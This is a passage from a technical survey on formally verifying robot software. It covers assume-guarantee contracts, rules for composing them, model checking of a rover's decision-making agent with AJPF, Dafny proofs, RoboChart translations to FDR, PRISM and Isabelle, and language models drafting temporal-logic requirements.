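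A component can also satisfy its contract without delivering its guarantee, by making its own assumption false. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, which looks at ROS 2 decision-making programs generated automatically from temporal logic. They test whether a specification lets the program prevent its environment from behaving as assumed. They also found realizable specifications whose generated programs entered loops from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. Their software therefore checks each generated program for such loops and does not turn a faulty one into executable code.

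### What other contract languages can express

A single RCL rule can cover all waypoints, but VANDA offers none of these checks. Other tools offer more checks but are usually less expressive.

| Language or tool | What the engineer writes | What the software can check |
|---|---|---|
| RCL with VANDA | First-order logic linked to ROS topics | Grammar; guarantees at runtime, through generated monitors |
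| FRET | Restricted English, translated into temporal logic with time limits; no quantifiers | Realizability |
| CoCoSpec | Contracts for components that run in step with one another; quantifiers allowed | Whether the components' contracts imply a given contract for the whole system |
| AGREE | Contracts attached to a model of the system's architecture | Whether the components' contracts imply the system's; realizability |
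| OCRA | Contracts in temporal logic | Whether the components' contracts refine the system's |
| Pacti | Linear inequalities over real numbers | Composition and refinement; can also calculate the contract of a missing component |

Pacti's current version handles only linear inequalities, so it suits energy or time budgets better than the agent's rules about commands. CoCoSpec assumes that components run in step, which fits a Simulink model more closely than ROS nodes, since these react to messages as they arrive.

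FRET could have exposed the agent's first defect, though only with care. A requirement in FRET has up to five main parts: the mode in which it applies, a condition, the component, the timing and the response. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) explains that FRET also draws a diagram of each requirement's meaning, which helps engineers to spot mistakes. Without quantifiers, an engineer would write the rules for waypoint 4 separately:

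`whenever at_4 & !inspected_4 Agent shall immediately satisfy inspect_4`

`whenever danger Agent shall immediately satisfy go_0`

The checker would find no conflict between these two, because `inspect_4` and `go_0` are independent yes-or-no variables and both can be true. The engineer has to add that the agent gives only one command at a time:

`Agent shall always satisfy !(inspect_4 & go_0)`

Timing also matters because, as Farrell and colleagues note, FRET interprets a requirement with no timing as "eventually". The conflict would then disappear, because the agent could inspect first and return later. The original contract form prevents this by placing a single ♢ in front of the whole guarantee, so one output has to satisfy every part.

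FRET can now also express probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues used an expert's experience of laboratory trials to turn "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions into a probability of at least 0.9, and "timely" into limits such as 30 seconds. The realizability checker does not take the probabilities into account. Formalizing requirements can also lose some of their meaning. One requirement told the robot to listen for the user's speech while it gave audio feedback, and another told it to stop the feedback when the user spoke, but both were translated into the same formula.

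### Drafting requirements with language models

Formalising the dressing robot's requirements took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert. Language models could shorten this work. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Single attempts succeeded between 63% of the time, for GPT 5-mini, and 83%, for GPT 5.2. More recent models may do better.

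The errors resemble those in the Jackal's contracts. The most common, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the requirement was violated. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of attempts to write it as a formula succeeded. A typical wrong formula stated that the override was permitted if neither condition held but did not forbid it if either did, so a system that always permitted the override would pass.

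Translating requirements into structured English before logic seems to help. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that translating into FRET's language first was significantly more accurate than translating directly into logic in one of its authors' projects, and cites other work that found improvements of 18–43% from such intermediate steps. The engineer can also read the intermediate version and run FRET's checks on it.

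Language models can draft assumptions as well as guarantees. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had them write both for Python functions from natural-language descriptions. An automatic verifier then found 14 real bugs, with significantly fewer false alarms than with guarantees alone. Without an assumption, a verifier also reports failures on inputs the function was never meant to handle. The study covered individual functions, whereas robot components exchange messages over time, so the result may not carry over to ROS.

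Mistakes in a draft matter more if a robot acts on it directly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a planner given a wrongly translated instruction will pursue the wrong task. Neither a realizability check nor a vacuity check would catch the faulty override formula, because a system can easily satisfy it and it isn't vacuous. An engineer could catch it by writing a few runs that the requirement should forbid, such as an override during one of the two excluded conditions, and testing whether the formula rejects them.

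## Deriving a system property from the contracts

Once every component has a contract, an engineer can work out what the contracts together imply. Luckcuck and colleagues provide a small set of inference rules for this and apply them by hand. Each rule has premises, which the engineer must establish, and a conclusion that follows if all the premises are true.

### Chains, branches and joins

The simplest rule, R1, covers components connected in a chain. For two components it has four premises:

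1. A₁(*i*₁) ⇒ ♢G₁(*o*₁). The first component satisfies its contract.
2. A₂(*i*₂) ⇒ ♢G₂(*o*₂). The second component satisfies its contract.
3. *o*₁ = *i*₂. The first component's output is the second component's input.
4. G₁(*o*₁) ⇒ A₂(*i*₂). Every output that satisfies the first guarantee also satisfies the second assumption.

The conclusion is A₁(*i*₁) ⇒ ♢G₂(*o*₂), which means that if the first component receives an input that satisfies its assumption, the second eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee. The two delays combine into one "eventually", which sets no time limit however long the chain is. The contracts must hold throughout the run, not only at the start, because the second component receives its input later.

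Checking premise 4 can reveal contracts that don't fit together. Cardoso and colleagues describe a detector that feeds a route planner, which feeds an agent that chooses the shortest route. In their description, the detector guarantees that it reports every real obstacle, while the planner assumes that every reported obstacle is real. Neither statement implies the other, so premise 4 requires a guarantee that the detector reports all the real obstacles and no others.

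R1's conclusion contains only the last guarantee in the chain, which in this example is that the agent chooses the shortest of the available routes. It omits the planner's guarantee that those routes avoid obstacles, so an engineer who needs that guarantee has to keep it as a separate result.

Two more rules cover branches and joins. In the table, ∪ combines two groups of variables into one.

| Rule | Arrangement | Connection | Implication to prove | Conclusion |
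|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Component 1 feeds 2 and 3 | *o*₁ = *i*₂ ∪ *i*₃ | G₁ ⇒ A₂ and G₁ ⇒ A₃ | A₁ ⇒ (♢G₂ ∧ ♢G₃) |
| R3 | Components 1 and 2 feed 3 | *i*₃ = *o*₁ ∪ *o*₂ | (G₁ ∧ G₂) ⇒ A₃ | (A₁ ∧ A₂) ⇒ ♢G₃ |

A fourth rule, R4, describes components whose messages travel in a loop. Luckcuck and colleagues obtain it by applying the other three rules to the parts of the loop. They assume that every component finishes its work and produces a correct result for each input. Proofs about loops usually also need an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, which they leave to future work. They omit proofs that the rules are sound because they consider the rules simple enough for this to be evident.

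### The Jackal derivation

The Jackal's agent takes inputs from Navigation and the radiation sensor, so Luckcuck and colleagues apply R3. The implication to prove is:

(G<sub>navigation</sub> ∧ G<sub>sensor</sub>) ⇒ *radiationStatus* ∈ {*red*, *orange*, *green*}

They observe that this is true by the definition of *radiationStatus*. The variable's type contains only these three colours, so the right-hand side is true whatever the other two components do. R3 then gives the system property:

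(there is exactly one estimated position ∧ 0 ≤ *r*) ⇒ ♢G<sub>agent</sub>

Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that the agent's guarantee depends on Navigation and the radiation sensor working correctly, but the derivation doesn't establish this. Every step would still be valid if the sensor's guarantee were "true", which any program satisfies. A sensor that always reports green would break its own contract, but the agent could still meet its guarantee while driving from one dangerous waypoint to the next.

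The derived property is weaker than the agent's own contract. The agent's assumption is always true, so its contract already gives ♢G<sub>agent</sub> for any input it receives, and the derivation adds two conditions. The other components contribute only messages, which the agent needs before it can respond.

The type also rests on an unstated assumption that the program sends only the three colour words. Luckcuck and colleagues know this is true of this program, but the status is an ordinary string in ROS and the rule never checks the assumption.

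Suppose the agent's assumption instead concerned the meaning of the colour, for example that, after an inspection, the status is red whenever the reading was 250 or more. The engineer would then need the sensor's guarantee to prove the implication, and replacing that guarantee with "true" would make the proof fail.

R3's premise about connections has a different fault. It requires the agent's inputs to be exactly the outputs of the other two components. Navigation supplies *at*, and the sensor supplies *radiationStatus* and *inspected*, but neither supplies the agent's remaining input, *wayP*, which maps coordinates to waypoint numbers. The simplest repair is to treat *wayP* as a constant. Someone still has to check the map, because if it is wrong, the rover could satisfy every contract while inspecting the wrong places.

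R1 is more informative about Localisation and Navigation. Navigation assumes exactly one estimated position, which Localisation guarantees. Adding Localisation to the derivation therefore removes the condition about position, leaving only 0 ≤ *r*, which concerns the sensor hardware.

### Inputs that arrive at different times

R3 requires all the inputs of the joined component to be available at the same time, but the contracts only guarantee that each will arrive eventually. If *p* is true only at second 1 and *q* only at second 2, then ♢*p* and ♢*q* are both true, but ♢(*p* ∧ *q*) is false because *p* and *q* are never true together.

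Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that a component's outputs persist once generated, and they leave the engineer to ensure this. If *p* and *q* each become true and stay true, both are true from some moment on.

A program can store a message it receives, but the message may stop being true while it is stored. Suppose the sensor reports green at waypoint 4, and the rover then drives to waypoint 5, where the radiation is red. Navigation reports the arrival, but the agent still has the green reading from waypoint 4. If the confirmation that waypoint 5 has been inspected arrives before the new colour, the agent has a position at 5, a completed inspection and a green status. Its first guarantee then requires it to go on to waypoint 6. Both inputs were available together, as R3 requires, but they described different places.

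An engineer could prevent this by attaching a waypoint number to each status and letting the agent leave waypoint 5 only on a green status for that waypoint. The general form of the contracts doesn't include such a link, and Luckcuck and colleagues deliberately leave open whether one stream runs faster than another. If Navigation sent ten messages for every one from the sensor and the agent paired them one to one, the positions would fall further and further behind the readings.

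The persistence assumption also conflicts with Navigation's printed contract. Under that contract, *at* can be true only during a move command, so the arrival cannot persist until the sensor has responded.

### Contracts that depend on each other

Luckcuck and colleagues also assume that no contracts depend on each other in a circle. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show why this matters with two variables, *c* and *d*, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Each process guarantees that the variable it writes will eventually be 1 if the other variable is eventually 1. Both processes satisfy their contracts, but when they run together both variables stay at 0 forever. In a robot, a planner that waits for a map and a mapper that waits for a route would get stuck in the same way.

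Circular reasoning does work for the same two processes if each guarantee is that the variable is always 0. The variable *c* can change only after *d* has changed, and *d* only after *c*, so neither can change first. This argument requires "always 0" to be a safety property, meaning that any violation happens at a particular moment. The contracts of Luckcuck and colleagues all have "eventually" in front of the guarantee, and a failure of "eventually 1" does not happen at a particular moment, so the argument does not apply to them.

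Even for safety properties, an ordinary implication from assumption to guarantee is too weak. Abadi and Lamport point out that it lets a component break its guarantee as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. They instead require the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption.

Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used a theorem prover to check a rule that includes this extra step. Write *p* ▷ *q* for "if *p* has been true at every earlier moment, *q* is true now". The rule is then:

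- The first component ensures that P₂ ▷ P₁ is always true.
- The second component ensures that P₁ ▷ P₂ is always true.
- Therefore the two together ensure □(P₁ ∧ P₂).

The proof is by induction over time. At the first moment there is nothing earlier to rely on, so each component must satisfy its own property without help. At every later moment, each can rely on what the other has done so far. The copying processes meet these conditions if P₁ is "*c* is 0" and P₂ is "*d* is 0". They don't meet them if the properties are "*c* is eventually 1" and "*d* is eventually 1", because at the first moment neither process can ensure its property without the other.

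Rushby also gives a real example, the Time-Triggered Architecture for networks of embedded computers. Synchronising the computers' clocks requires information about which computers belong to the group, and determining this requires synchronised clocks. But synchronisation in one round depends on membership in the previous round, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that, so the dependence is not circular once time is taken into account.

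The same idea can cover some "eventually" properties. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, applies it to a processor in which an instruction finishes only if its inputs arrive, and its inputs arrive only if earlier instructions finish. An instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one time step before the one that uses it, so the proof for instructions entering at time *t* needs to assume results only from those that entered by *t* − 1. McMillan's method requires at least one such delay in every circle of dependent properties. Using this method, a model checker proved in 3.2 seconds that every instruction finishes, for any number of registers and execution units.

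A sound rule can fail to prove some true properties, so being unable to complete a proof with a particular rule doesn't show that the robot is faulty. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several circular rules have this limitation and presents one that avoids it. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) describes another approach, which uses one component twice without making any property depend on itself. The second component establishes an assumption that the first needs, the first then establishes an assumption for the second, and the second finally establishes the system property.

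The Jackal's messages also travel in a loop, because the agent sends commands to Navigation and the sensor and receives their outputs. The printed contracts are not circular, since neither component's contract includes an assumption about the command. However, REQ4 requires that the rover eventually inspects every waypoint or abandons the mission, and a proof of this has to follow the loop. For example, the rover arrives at waypoint 4, inspects it, receives the command to move to waypoint 5, and arrives there. Each event depends only on earlier ones, so induction over the waypoints is a natural way to prove the requirement.

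The proof fails at the last of these events. Navigation's contract covers when to report an arrival, but no contract requires the rover to reach its destination. Even with the agent's contract repaired, the rover could satisfy all four contracts without ever leaving the entrance, while the agent keeps commanding it to move to waypoint 1. REQ4 would then never be satisfied. The simulation tests of Navigation included driving to a destination, but the derivation cannot use that evidence until someone adds it to the contract.

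### Starting from the system property

The alternative is to write the system property first and check whether the contracts imply it. Abadi and Lamport draw a related distinction between dividing a given system and combining given parts. When engineers divide a system, they know that each component's environment consists of the other components. Developers who write a reusable component don't know where others will use it, so they must state its assumptions explicitly. Most ROS packages are reusable in this sense.

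Bourbouh and colleagues started from the system property for their inspection rover, "battery > 0" at all times. In CoCoSim, they made this the contract of the whole navigation system and attached contracts to its components. The model checker Kind2 then showed that the component contracts imply the system contract. The proof needed only two components, the battery monitor and the hardware interface. The hardware interface signals that the rover must recharge if the battery cannot cover both the route to the next goal and the route from there to the charger.

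Luckcuck and colleagues later applied their own rules to the same rover. They used R2 to connect the goal reasoning agent to two planners, one for routes to the charger and one for routes to other destinations. They then used R3 to connect both planners and the battery monitor to the interface. They derived that the rover eventually computes its battery use correctly and stays at the charger until it has fully recharged, but could not derive that the battery never runs out. Both methods showed that the planned routes avoid obstacles.

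They attribute the difference to CoCoSim's need for a stated system property, which gave the model checker a target. The form of the rules also contributes, because their conclusions are all about what eventually happens and none restricts what happens before then. A rover could run out of battery, be carried to the charger by someone, and still eventually recharge fully. To prove that the battery never runs out, an engineer needs an invariant that holds at every step, for example that the remaining charge is enough to cover the route to the charger.

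Luckcuck and colleagues consider their approach more flexible and suggest that it is useful for robots with previously unknown emergent properties. But R1, R2 and R3 can only show under what conditions guarantees already written into contracts hold together, so they cannot derive a property that no contract mentions. They are more useful for finding mismatched contracts, especially between components from different developers.

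Starting from the system property has its own drawbacks. The property can refer only to quantities available in the model, so Bourbouh and colleagues had to add the remaining battery power as an output. They also assumed that the navigation system and the interface run at similar rates. The result also depends on the predicted energy use. If those predictions are wrong, their hazard analysis requires the rover to abandon its goal and return to the charger.

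## Model checking the decision-making agent

The rules for combining contracts assume that each component satisfies its own contract. Luckcuck and colleagues checked this assumption for the Jackal's agent by running the model checker AJPF directly on its GWENDOLEN program.

### How the agent runs

A GWENDOLEN plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs that must be true for the plan to apply. The body lists what the agent then does, which can include adding or removing beliefs, adopting goals and sending commands to the rest of the robot.

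The Jackal's agent starts with the coordinates of the waypoints, the order in which to visit them, and the goal of inspecting waypoint 1. It has plans for five events:

- When the agent has a goal to inspect waypoint *i*, has no belief that there is danger and is not heading for the entrance, it adds the belief *going*(*i*) and sends a command to move there.
- When move_base reports success (code 3), the agent carries out `-going(L1), inspect, +inspected(L1), +!inspect(L2)`. It deletes the belief that it is going to the current waypoint L1, sends the inspect command, records L1 as inspected, and adopts the goal of inspecting the next waypoint, L2.
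- When the agent learns that the radiation is orange or red, it adds *going*(0) and sends a command to move to the entrance.
- When the rover arrives at the entrance, the agent stops.
- When move_base reports failure (code 2), the agent prints "Failure" and does nothing else.

The last plan can strand the rover if move_base stops trying to reach waypoint 5, because the agent then neither tries again nor returns to the entrance. The mission may therefore never reach the end that REQ4 requires. This behaviour doesn't violate the agent's contract, which has no guarantee about failed movements.

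### How AJPF explores the program

The GWENDOLEN interpreter is a Java program. AJPF runs it on a modified Java virtual machine, which records each point where execution could continue in more than one way and later returns to try the alternatives. AJPF can only run Java, so the verification cannot include ROS, move_base or the Gazebo simulator. The engineer instead writes a Java verification environment that supplies the agent's inputs.

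Dennis and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the environment generates a new random set of inputs each time the agent acts, and AJPF explores every possible set. They treat reasoning as instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts, and AJPF does not check cases where a message arrives halfway through a decision.

This search is good at finding combinations that testers overlook. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a satellite-control agent that they had already tested in simulation and on physical hardware. AJPF found cases that the tests had missed, such as a report that a thruster had broken again after a successful repair, and the team added plans to handle these cases.

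### Translating the contract

As in the Curiosity example, B marks a belief and A marks an action. AJPF's notation handles decimal numbers poorly, so Luckcuck and colleagues replaced coordinates with waypoint numbers and translated each part of the contract as follows.

| In the contract | In the AJPF formula |
|---|---|
| The rover is at waypoint *i* | B *going*(*i*) ∧ B *movebase_result*(_, 3) |
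| Waypoint *i* has been inspected | B *inspected*(*i*) |
| The radiation is red or orange | B *danger_red* ∨ B *danger_orange* |
| There is no waypoint *i* + 1 | B *going*(12) ∧ B *movebase_result*(_, 3) |
| The command is to move to waypoint *i* | B *going*(*i*) |
| The command is to inspect waypoint *i* | A *inspect* |

The underscore matches any message number. Let *clear* mean that the agent has none of the beliefs *danger_red*, *danger_orange* and *going*(0). Guarantee 1, that the rover moves on after a safe inspection, then becomes this formula for waypoint 4:

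□(B *going*(4) ∧ B *movebase_result*(_, 3) ∧ *clear* ⇒ ♢B *going*(5))

The researchers wrote one such formula for each waypoint from 0 to 11, and another for sending the rover from waypoint 12 to the entrance. They wrote 12 formulas for guarantee 2 and two for guarantee 3, one for each dangerous colour. For guarantee 1, they left out the condition that the agent has inspected the waypoint, which makes those formulas stricter than the contract.

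The translation of the move command is weaker than the original because it refers to a belief instead of an action. If a programmer deleted the move command from the first plan, the agent would still add *going*(5) and satisfy the formula above. The printed plan contains the command, but the formulas don't check for it.

Guarantee 2 has a similar problem, which Luckcuck and colleagues noticed. For waypoint 4, the direct translation is:

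□(B *going*(4) ∧ B *movebase_result*(_, 3) ∧ *clear* ⇒ ♢A *inspect*)

The program's inspect command doesn't name a waypoint, so an agent could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the formula when it inspects waypoint 5. The researchers therefore checked a second version, which requires the agent to eventually believe that it has inspected waypoint 4. The printed formula ends in B *inspect*, a belief that none of the printed plans adds, but their explanation shows that they meant B *inspected*(4).

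The second version is only as reliable as the agent's beliefs. The contract treats *inspected*(4) as an input from the radiation sensor, but in the program the agent adds this belief itself, right after sending the command, without waiting for the sensor's confirmation. If the command gets lost, the agent still believes it has inspected the waypoint.

The printed plans may also let the agent record an inspection that never took place. Suppose the agent learns of danger on the way to waypoint 5. It adds *going*(0) but keeps *going*(5). When the rover reaches the entrance, the plan for arriving at an ordinary waypoint and the plan for stopping both apply. If the arrival plan has priority, the agent inspects the entrance and records waypoint 5 as inspected. Luckcuck and colleagues print only the main parts of the program, so the unprinted parts may prevent this. Their formulas would not detect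 the error, because they require certain beliefs to appear but do not forbid false ones.

### What the verification environment leaves out

Dennis calls a verification environment unstructured if any combination of inputs can arrive in any order. In one example, a cruise-control agent has four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. In an unstructured environment, any of the 16 combinations can follow each action. A structured environment excludes some of them. Dennis assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, which left 10 combinations and made the check about four times faster.

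Dennis then removed the code that overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. The faulty agent violated the required property in the unstructured environment but satisfied it in the structured one, which assumed that the driver never did this. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a runtime monitor correctly reported that the assumption was false. The method generates the monitor and the verification environment from the same formal description, so both use the same assumptions. The monitor only gives a warning, and the engineer still has to decide how the car should respond.

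A model-checking result is vacuous if the environment never generates the input that the property is about. For example, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) checks a stopping agent in an environment whose published part never generates the input reporting that the agent is too close to an obstacle.

An unstructured environment has the opposite problem. It includes runs in which no movement ever succeeds, so even a correct agent may never reach its goal. Dennis and colleagues deal with this by writing assumptions about the environment into the formula. For the satellite, they checked that if every request for a plan gets an answer and every plan works, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position. These assumptions are easier to see in the formula than they would be in the environment's Java code.

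The Jackal results also depend on the environment. Suppose the rover reaches waypoint 4 while the agent has no belief that there is danger, inspects the waypoint, and then learns that the radiation is red. The printed plans send it back to the entrance, as REQ3 requires. But the formula for guarantee 1 already applied when the rover arrived, and it requires the agent to head for waypoint 5 eventually, so it is false on this run. If AJPF verified the formula, either the environment never generated such a run or the full program differs from the printed plans. Luckcuck and colleagues' paper doesn't describe the environment, so a reader would have to look for it in their published code. The formula is easy to repair by letting the agent either head for waypoint 5 or come to believe that there is danger.

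Engineers restrict environments mainly because AJPF is slow. Dennis and colleagues ran the satellite checks in the table on a dual-core laptop. The last two rows show Dennis's cruise-control checks.

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
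| Leader of four satellites that change formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Cruise control, unstructured environment | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Cruise control, structured environment | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The satellite rows concern different properties, so they show only roughly how much longer checking takes with each added failure. The number of states doesn't determine the time, because some agents need much more reasoning to get from one state to the next. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) also criticises AJPF as particularly slow, and points out that the largest case in a comparison of AJPF with two other model checkers had only 408 states. Faster computers help, but in an unstructured environment each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of input combinations.

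### The Dafny replacement

The Dafny version of the Jackal's agent avoids this search. It is a single method that takes the waypoints, the rover's position, the radiation colour and whether the wheels are ready, and returns a list of commands. Dafny turns the method and its contract into logical formulas, and the automatic prover Z3 shows that the contract holds for every permitted input. The engineer doesn't need a verification environment but has to write loop invariants to help the prover. Luckcuck and colleagues also had to add a time variable so Dafny could prove that the method finishes. The variable increases by 20 on each pass through the loop, which ends when the variable reaches 200.

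The proof establishes which commands are in the list but not their order. At an uninspected red waypoint, for example, either the inspection or the return to the entrance may come first. The radiation colour stays the same during all ten passes through the method's loop. The programmer who rewrites the method as a ROS node has to decide in what order to carry out the commands and when to call the method again with a new reading, and the proof covers neither decision. Luckcuck and colleagues consider the rewriting relatively straightforward because Dafny resembles languages such as Python.

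AJPF checks the GWENDOLEN program as written, but not the Java code that links it to ROS. In the Curiosity agent that Cardoso and colleagues describe, this code turns ROS messages into beliefs and publishes the agent's actions. During model checking, the verification environment replaces this code.

### From choices to the world

If AJPF verification succeeds, the agent makes the required choices, given its beliefs, in every run the verification environment can generate. Dennis and colleagues describe this as replacing □¬*bad*, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B ¬*bad*. They say the second formula means that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but that is the weaker statement □¬B *bad*.

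The guards in the Jackal's plans use the weaker form, testing only that the agent does not believe there is danger. This test also passes when the radiation sensor has failed and sends nothing. The agent would then continue from waypoint to waypoint and still satisfy every formula. A safer guard would require the agent to believe that the latest reading was green.

A conclusion about the world needs further assumptions. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a trapped person. AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes that it has been in all nine squares. To prove that the robot finds the person, they added three assumptions:

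- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

An automatic theorem prover then derived the result. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched. The second assumption is unrealistic for this program. The agent adds the belief that it is in the new square before it sends the movement command, so the belief is false while the robot travels.

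For the Jackal, the corresponding assumptions are that the rover is close enough to the waypoint when move_base reports success, that the agent receives the correct radiation colour in time, and that the rover carries out the agent's commands. AJPF cannot check any of these assumptions, so evidence for them has to come from the other components and the software that connects them to the agent.

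## Modelling the control software in RoboChart

When verifiers describe the same decisions twice, as in the Curiosity study, the two descriptions may conflict. RoboChart, a modelling language from the University of York, can avoid this duplication. Engineers draw the control software once, as a set of state machines, and a program called RoboTool translates the drawing into the input languages of several verification tools.

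### A robot that walks at random

A complete RoboChart model, called a module, contains a robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform represents the physical robot and lists the variables, operations and events through which the software interacts with it. Each controller contains state machines that run in parallel. These resemble the state machines of UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, but can also have clocks and junctions that select the next transition probabilistically.

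Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, illustrate the language with a robot that walks along a line. It starts at position 0 and flips a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. Two constants, MaxDist and MaxSteps, limit how far it can go and how many steps it can take. The machine has two states, Move and Stuck:

- While the robot is between the two ends of the line and has steps left, the machine goes from Move to a probabilistic junction. One branch subtracts 1 from the position and signals `left`, and the other adds 1 and signals `right`. Both lead back to Move.
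- At either end of the line, the robot can only step back towards the origin.
- When the step count reaches MaxSteps, the machine enters Stuck and stays there.

In one version, the step count returns to 0 whenever the robot is back at the origin, as if it had recharged.

Another constant sets the bias of the coin. Ye and Woodcock define it as the probability of a step to the right, but their transitions use it as the probability of a step to the left. This slip makes no difference if the coin is fair, but if it is biased, a verifier will analyse the robot in the diagram, which differs from the one described in the text.

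### Four translations of one diagram

For questions about the order of events, RoboTool produces a model in CSP, the notation that Cardoso and colleagues used for Curiosity's messages. The FDR model checker explores the possible sequences of events, called traces. If MaxDist is 1, for example, `right, left` is a possible trace of the random walk but `right, right` is not, because one step to the right takes the robot to the end of the line. FDR can also check whether a state is reachable and whether the machine can deadlock, reaching a point where nothing further can happen. FDR cannot analyse probabilities, so an engineer would have to replace the coin with a free choice between left and right.

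A second translation uses tock-CSP, which adds an event called `tock` to mark the passing of one unit of time. If the engineer added the action `wait(2)` to Move, at least two tocks would separate any two steps. Clocks can measure longer stretches of behaviour. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that searches for dangerous gas and resets a clock when it first meets an obstacle. If it meets another after a set period and has barely moved in between, the software treats the robot as stuck. A tock can stand for a millisecond or a second, and the model does not show whether the robot's computer is fast enough to meet these timings.

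To analyse probabilities, RoboTool generates a PRISM model whose states record the position, the step count and the machine's current state. With a fair coin and MaxSteps at 20, PRISM calculates that the robot returns to the origin 2.5 times on average before it gets stuck, or 4.7 times if it recharges there. The engineer has to give every constant a value. A PRISM model also receives no inputs from outside, so modelling a robot that reacts to its surroundings requires an extra module to supply them.

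Results from the PRISM translation can be misleading for two reasons. First, one RoboChart transition becomes several PRISM steps, so a limit of ten steps doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds. In a model of a robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light, Ye and Woodcock avoided this problem by making the model count its own time signals. Second, a diagram may allow two transitions without specifying which to take. If the engineer models the system as a Markov chain, each transition gets an equal probability, which may have no basis in the real robot. A Markov decision process leaves the choice open, and PRISM can then calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome across all possible ways of choosing. For a safety requirement, the highest probability of failure is usually the relevant number.

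The fourth translation produces a Z-Machine, a set of variables and operations in the theorem prover Isabelle. Its variables can be real numbers or integers of any size, which FDR cannot search exhaustively. In principle, one proof about the random walk could cover every value of MaxDist and MaxSteps. Yan and colleagues use Z-Machines only to prove that a state machine never deadlocks, and they describe this translation as simplified.

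### Whether the translations agree

The translations of a RoboChart diagram are not guaranteed to give it the same meaning. RoboChart's developers aim to relate them through a mathematical framework called Unifying Theories of Programming. But *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) notes that an established theory of probabilistic programs in this framework does not cover the way RoboChart machines react to their environment. The researchers defined the PRISM translation separately. Agreement would also have to be established for each of the other Isabelle versions, such as the one in *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (2018).

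Ye and Woodcock compared two translations on a real design, the high-voltage controller of an industrial painting robot. All five properties held in both PRISM and FDR. This is weak evidence that the translations agree, because one that left out some faulty behaviour would give the same five results. The controller also has no probabilities, so the comparison didn't test probabilistic behaviour, which is what engineers need PRISM for. Checking a deliberately broken controller with both tools would be more informative.

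The comparison does show how much the choice of translation can affect model size and running time. For one property, PRISM built a model with 5.1 billion states in 99 minutes, while FDR needed 20,186 states and 17 seconds. This is partly because the PRISM translation adds extra steps, and FDR also compresses its models. PRISM checked the fifth property, that every state is reachable, by simulating sample runs, which is enough because a single run that reaches a state proves it reachable.

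Ye and Woodcock report that the random walk is free of deadlock, although the machine can never leave the state Stuck. Their check presumably either makes an exception for Stuck or counts staying there as a step. Before comparing deadlock results from PRISM, FDR and Isabelle, an engineer should find out how each translation treats a state with no exit.

### From design to simulation

RoboSim is RoboChart's companion language for simulations. A RoboChart design can react whenever an event arrives, but a simulation usually works in cycles. A RoboSim model therefore does its processing and then waits for the event `exec` before it continues. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) explains that software can translate both the design and the simulation into CSP so that FDR can check whether the simulation refines the design. In the simplest form of refinement, every trace of the simulation must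 also be a trace of the design.

Suppose the design requires a robot to stop after detecting an obstacle, before it does anything else. A simulation in which the robot turns first would fail a trace refinement check, but one that does nothing would pass because it never produces a forbidden trace. CSP has stricter forms of refinement that also compare which events a process can refuse, which can catch some of these failures. None of them checks whether the simulated wheels and sensors behave like real ones.

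### From requirements to evidence

Yan and colleagues use RoboChart to produce evidence for assurance cases. An engineer rewrites a requirement in restricted English by filling in one of nine templates in Kapture, a commercial tool. Software then translates the rewritten requirement into a formal assertion. FDR checks assertions about deadlines and the order of events, PRISM checks those about probabilities and averages, and either FDR or Isabelle checks those about deadlock. The verification result replaces a placeholder in the assurance case.

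For the gas-detecting robot, one requirement is that the robot drops a flag when it finds a dangerous gas. In the template it becomes:

`When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen.`

Here `stop` is the event that reports the gas. The generated assertion permits any events until `stop` occurs. After that it permits only further `stop` events until `flag` occurs, and then the pattern starts again. FDR checks that every trace of the robot's model fits this pattern. A robot that finds the gas and then does nothing passes, because the pattern doesn't require the second event, here `flag`, to happen, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

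Their deadline template is stronger because it does not let time pass beyond the deadline until the required event has occurred. A controller that never produces the event while time passes therefore fails the check. An engineer who needs a response should set a deadline for it, even a long one.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to four robots:

| Robot | What they checked | Tool | Requirements |
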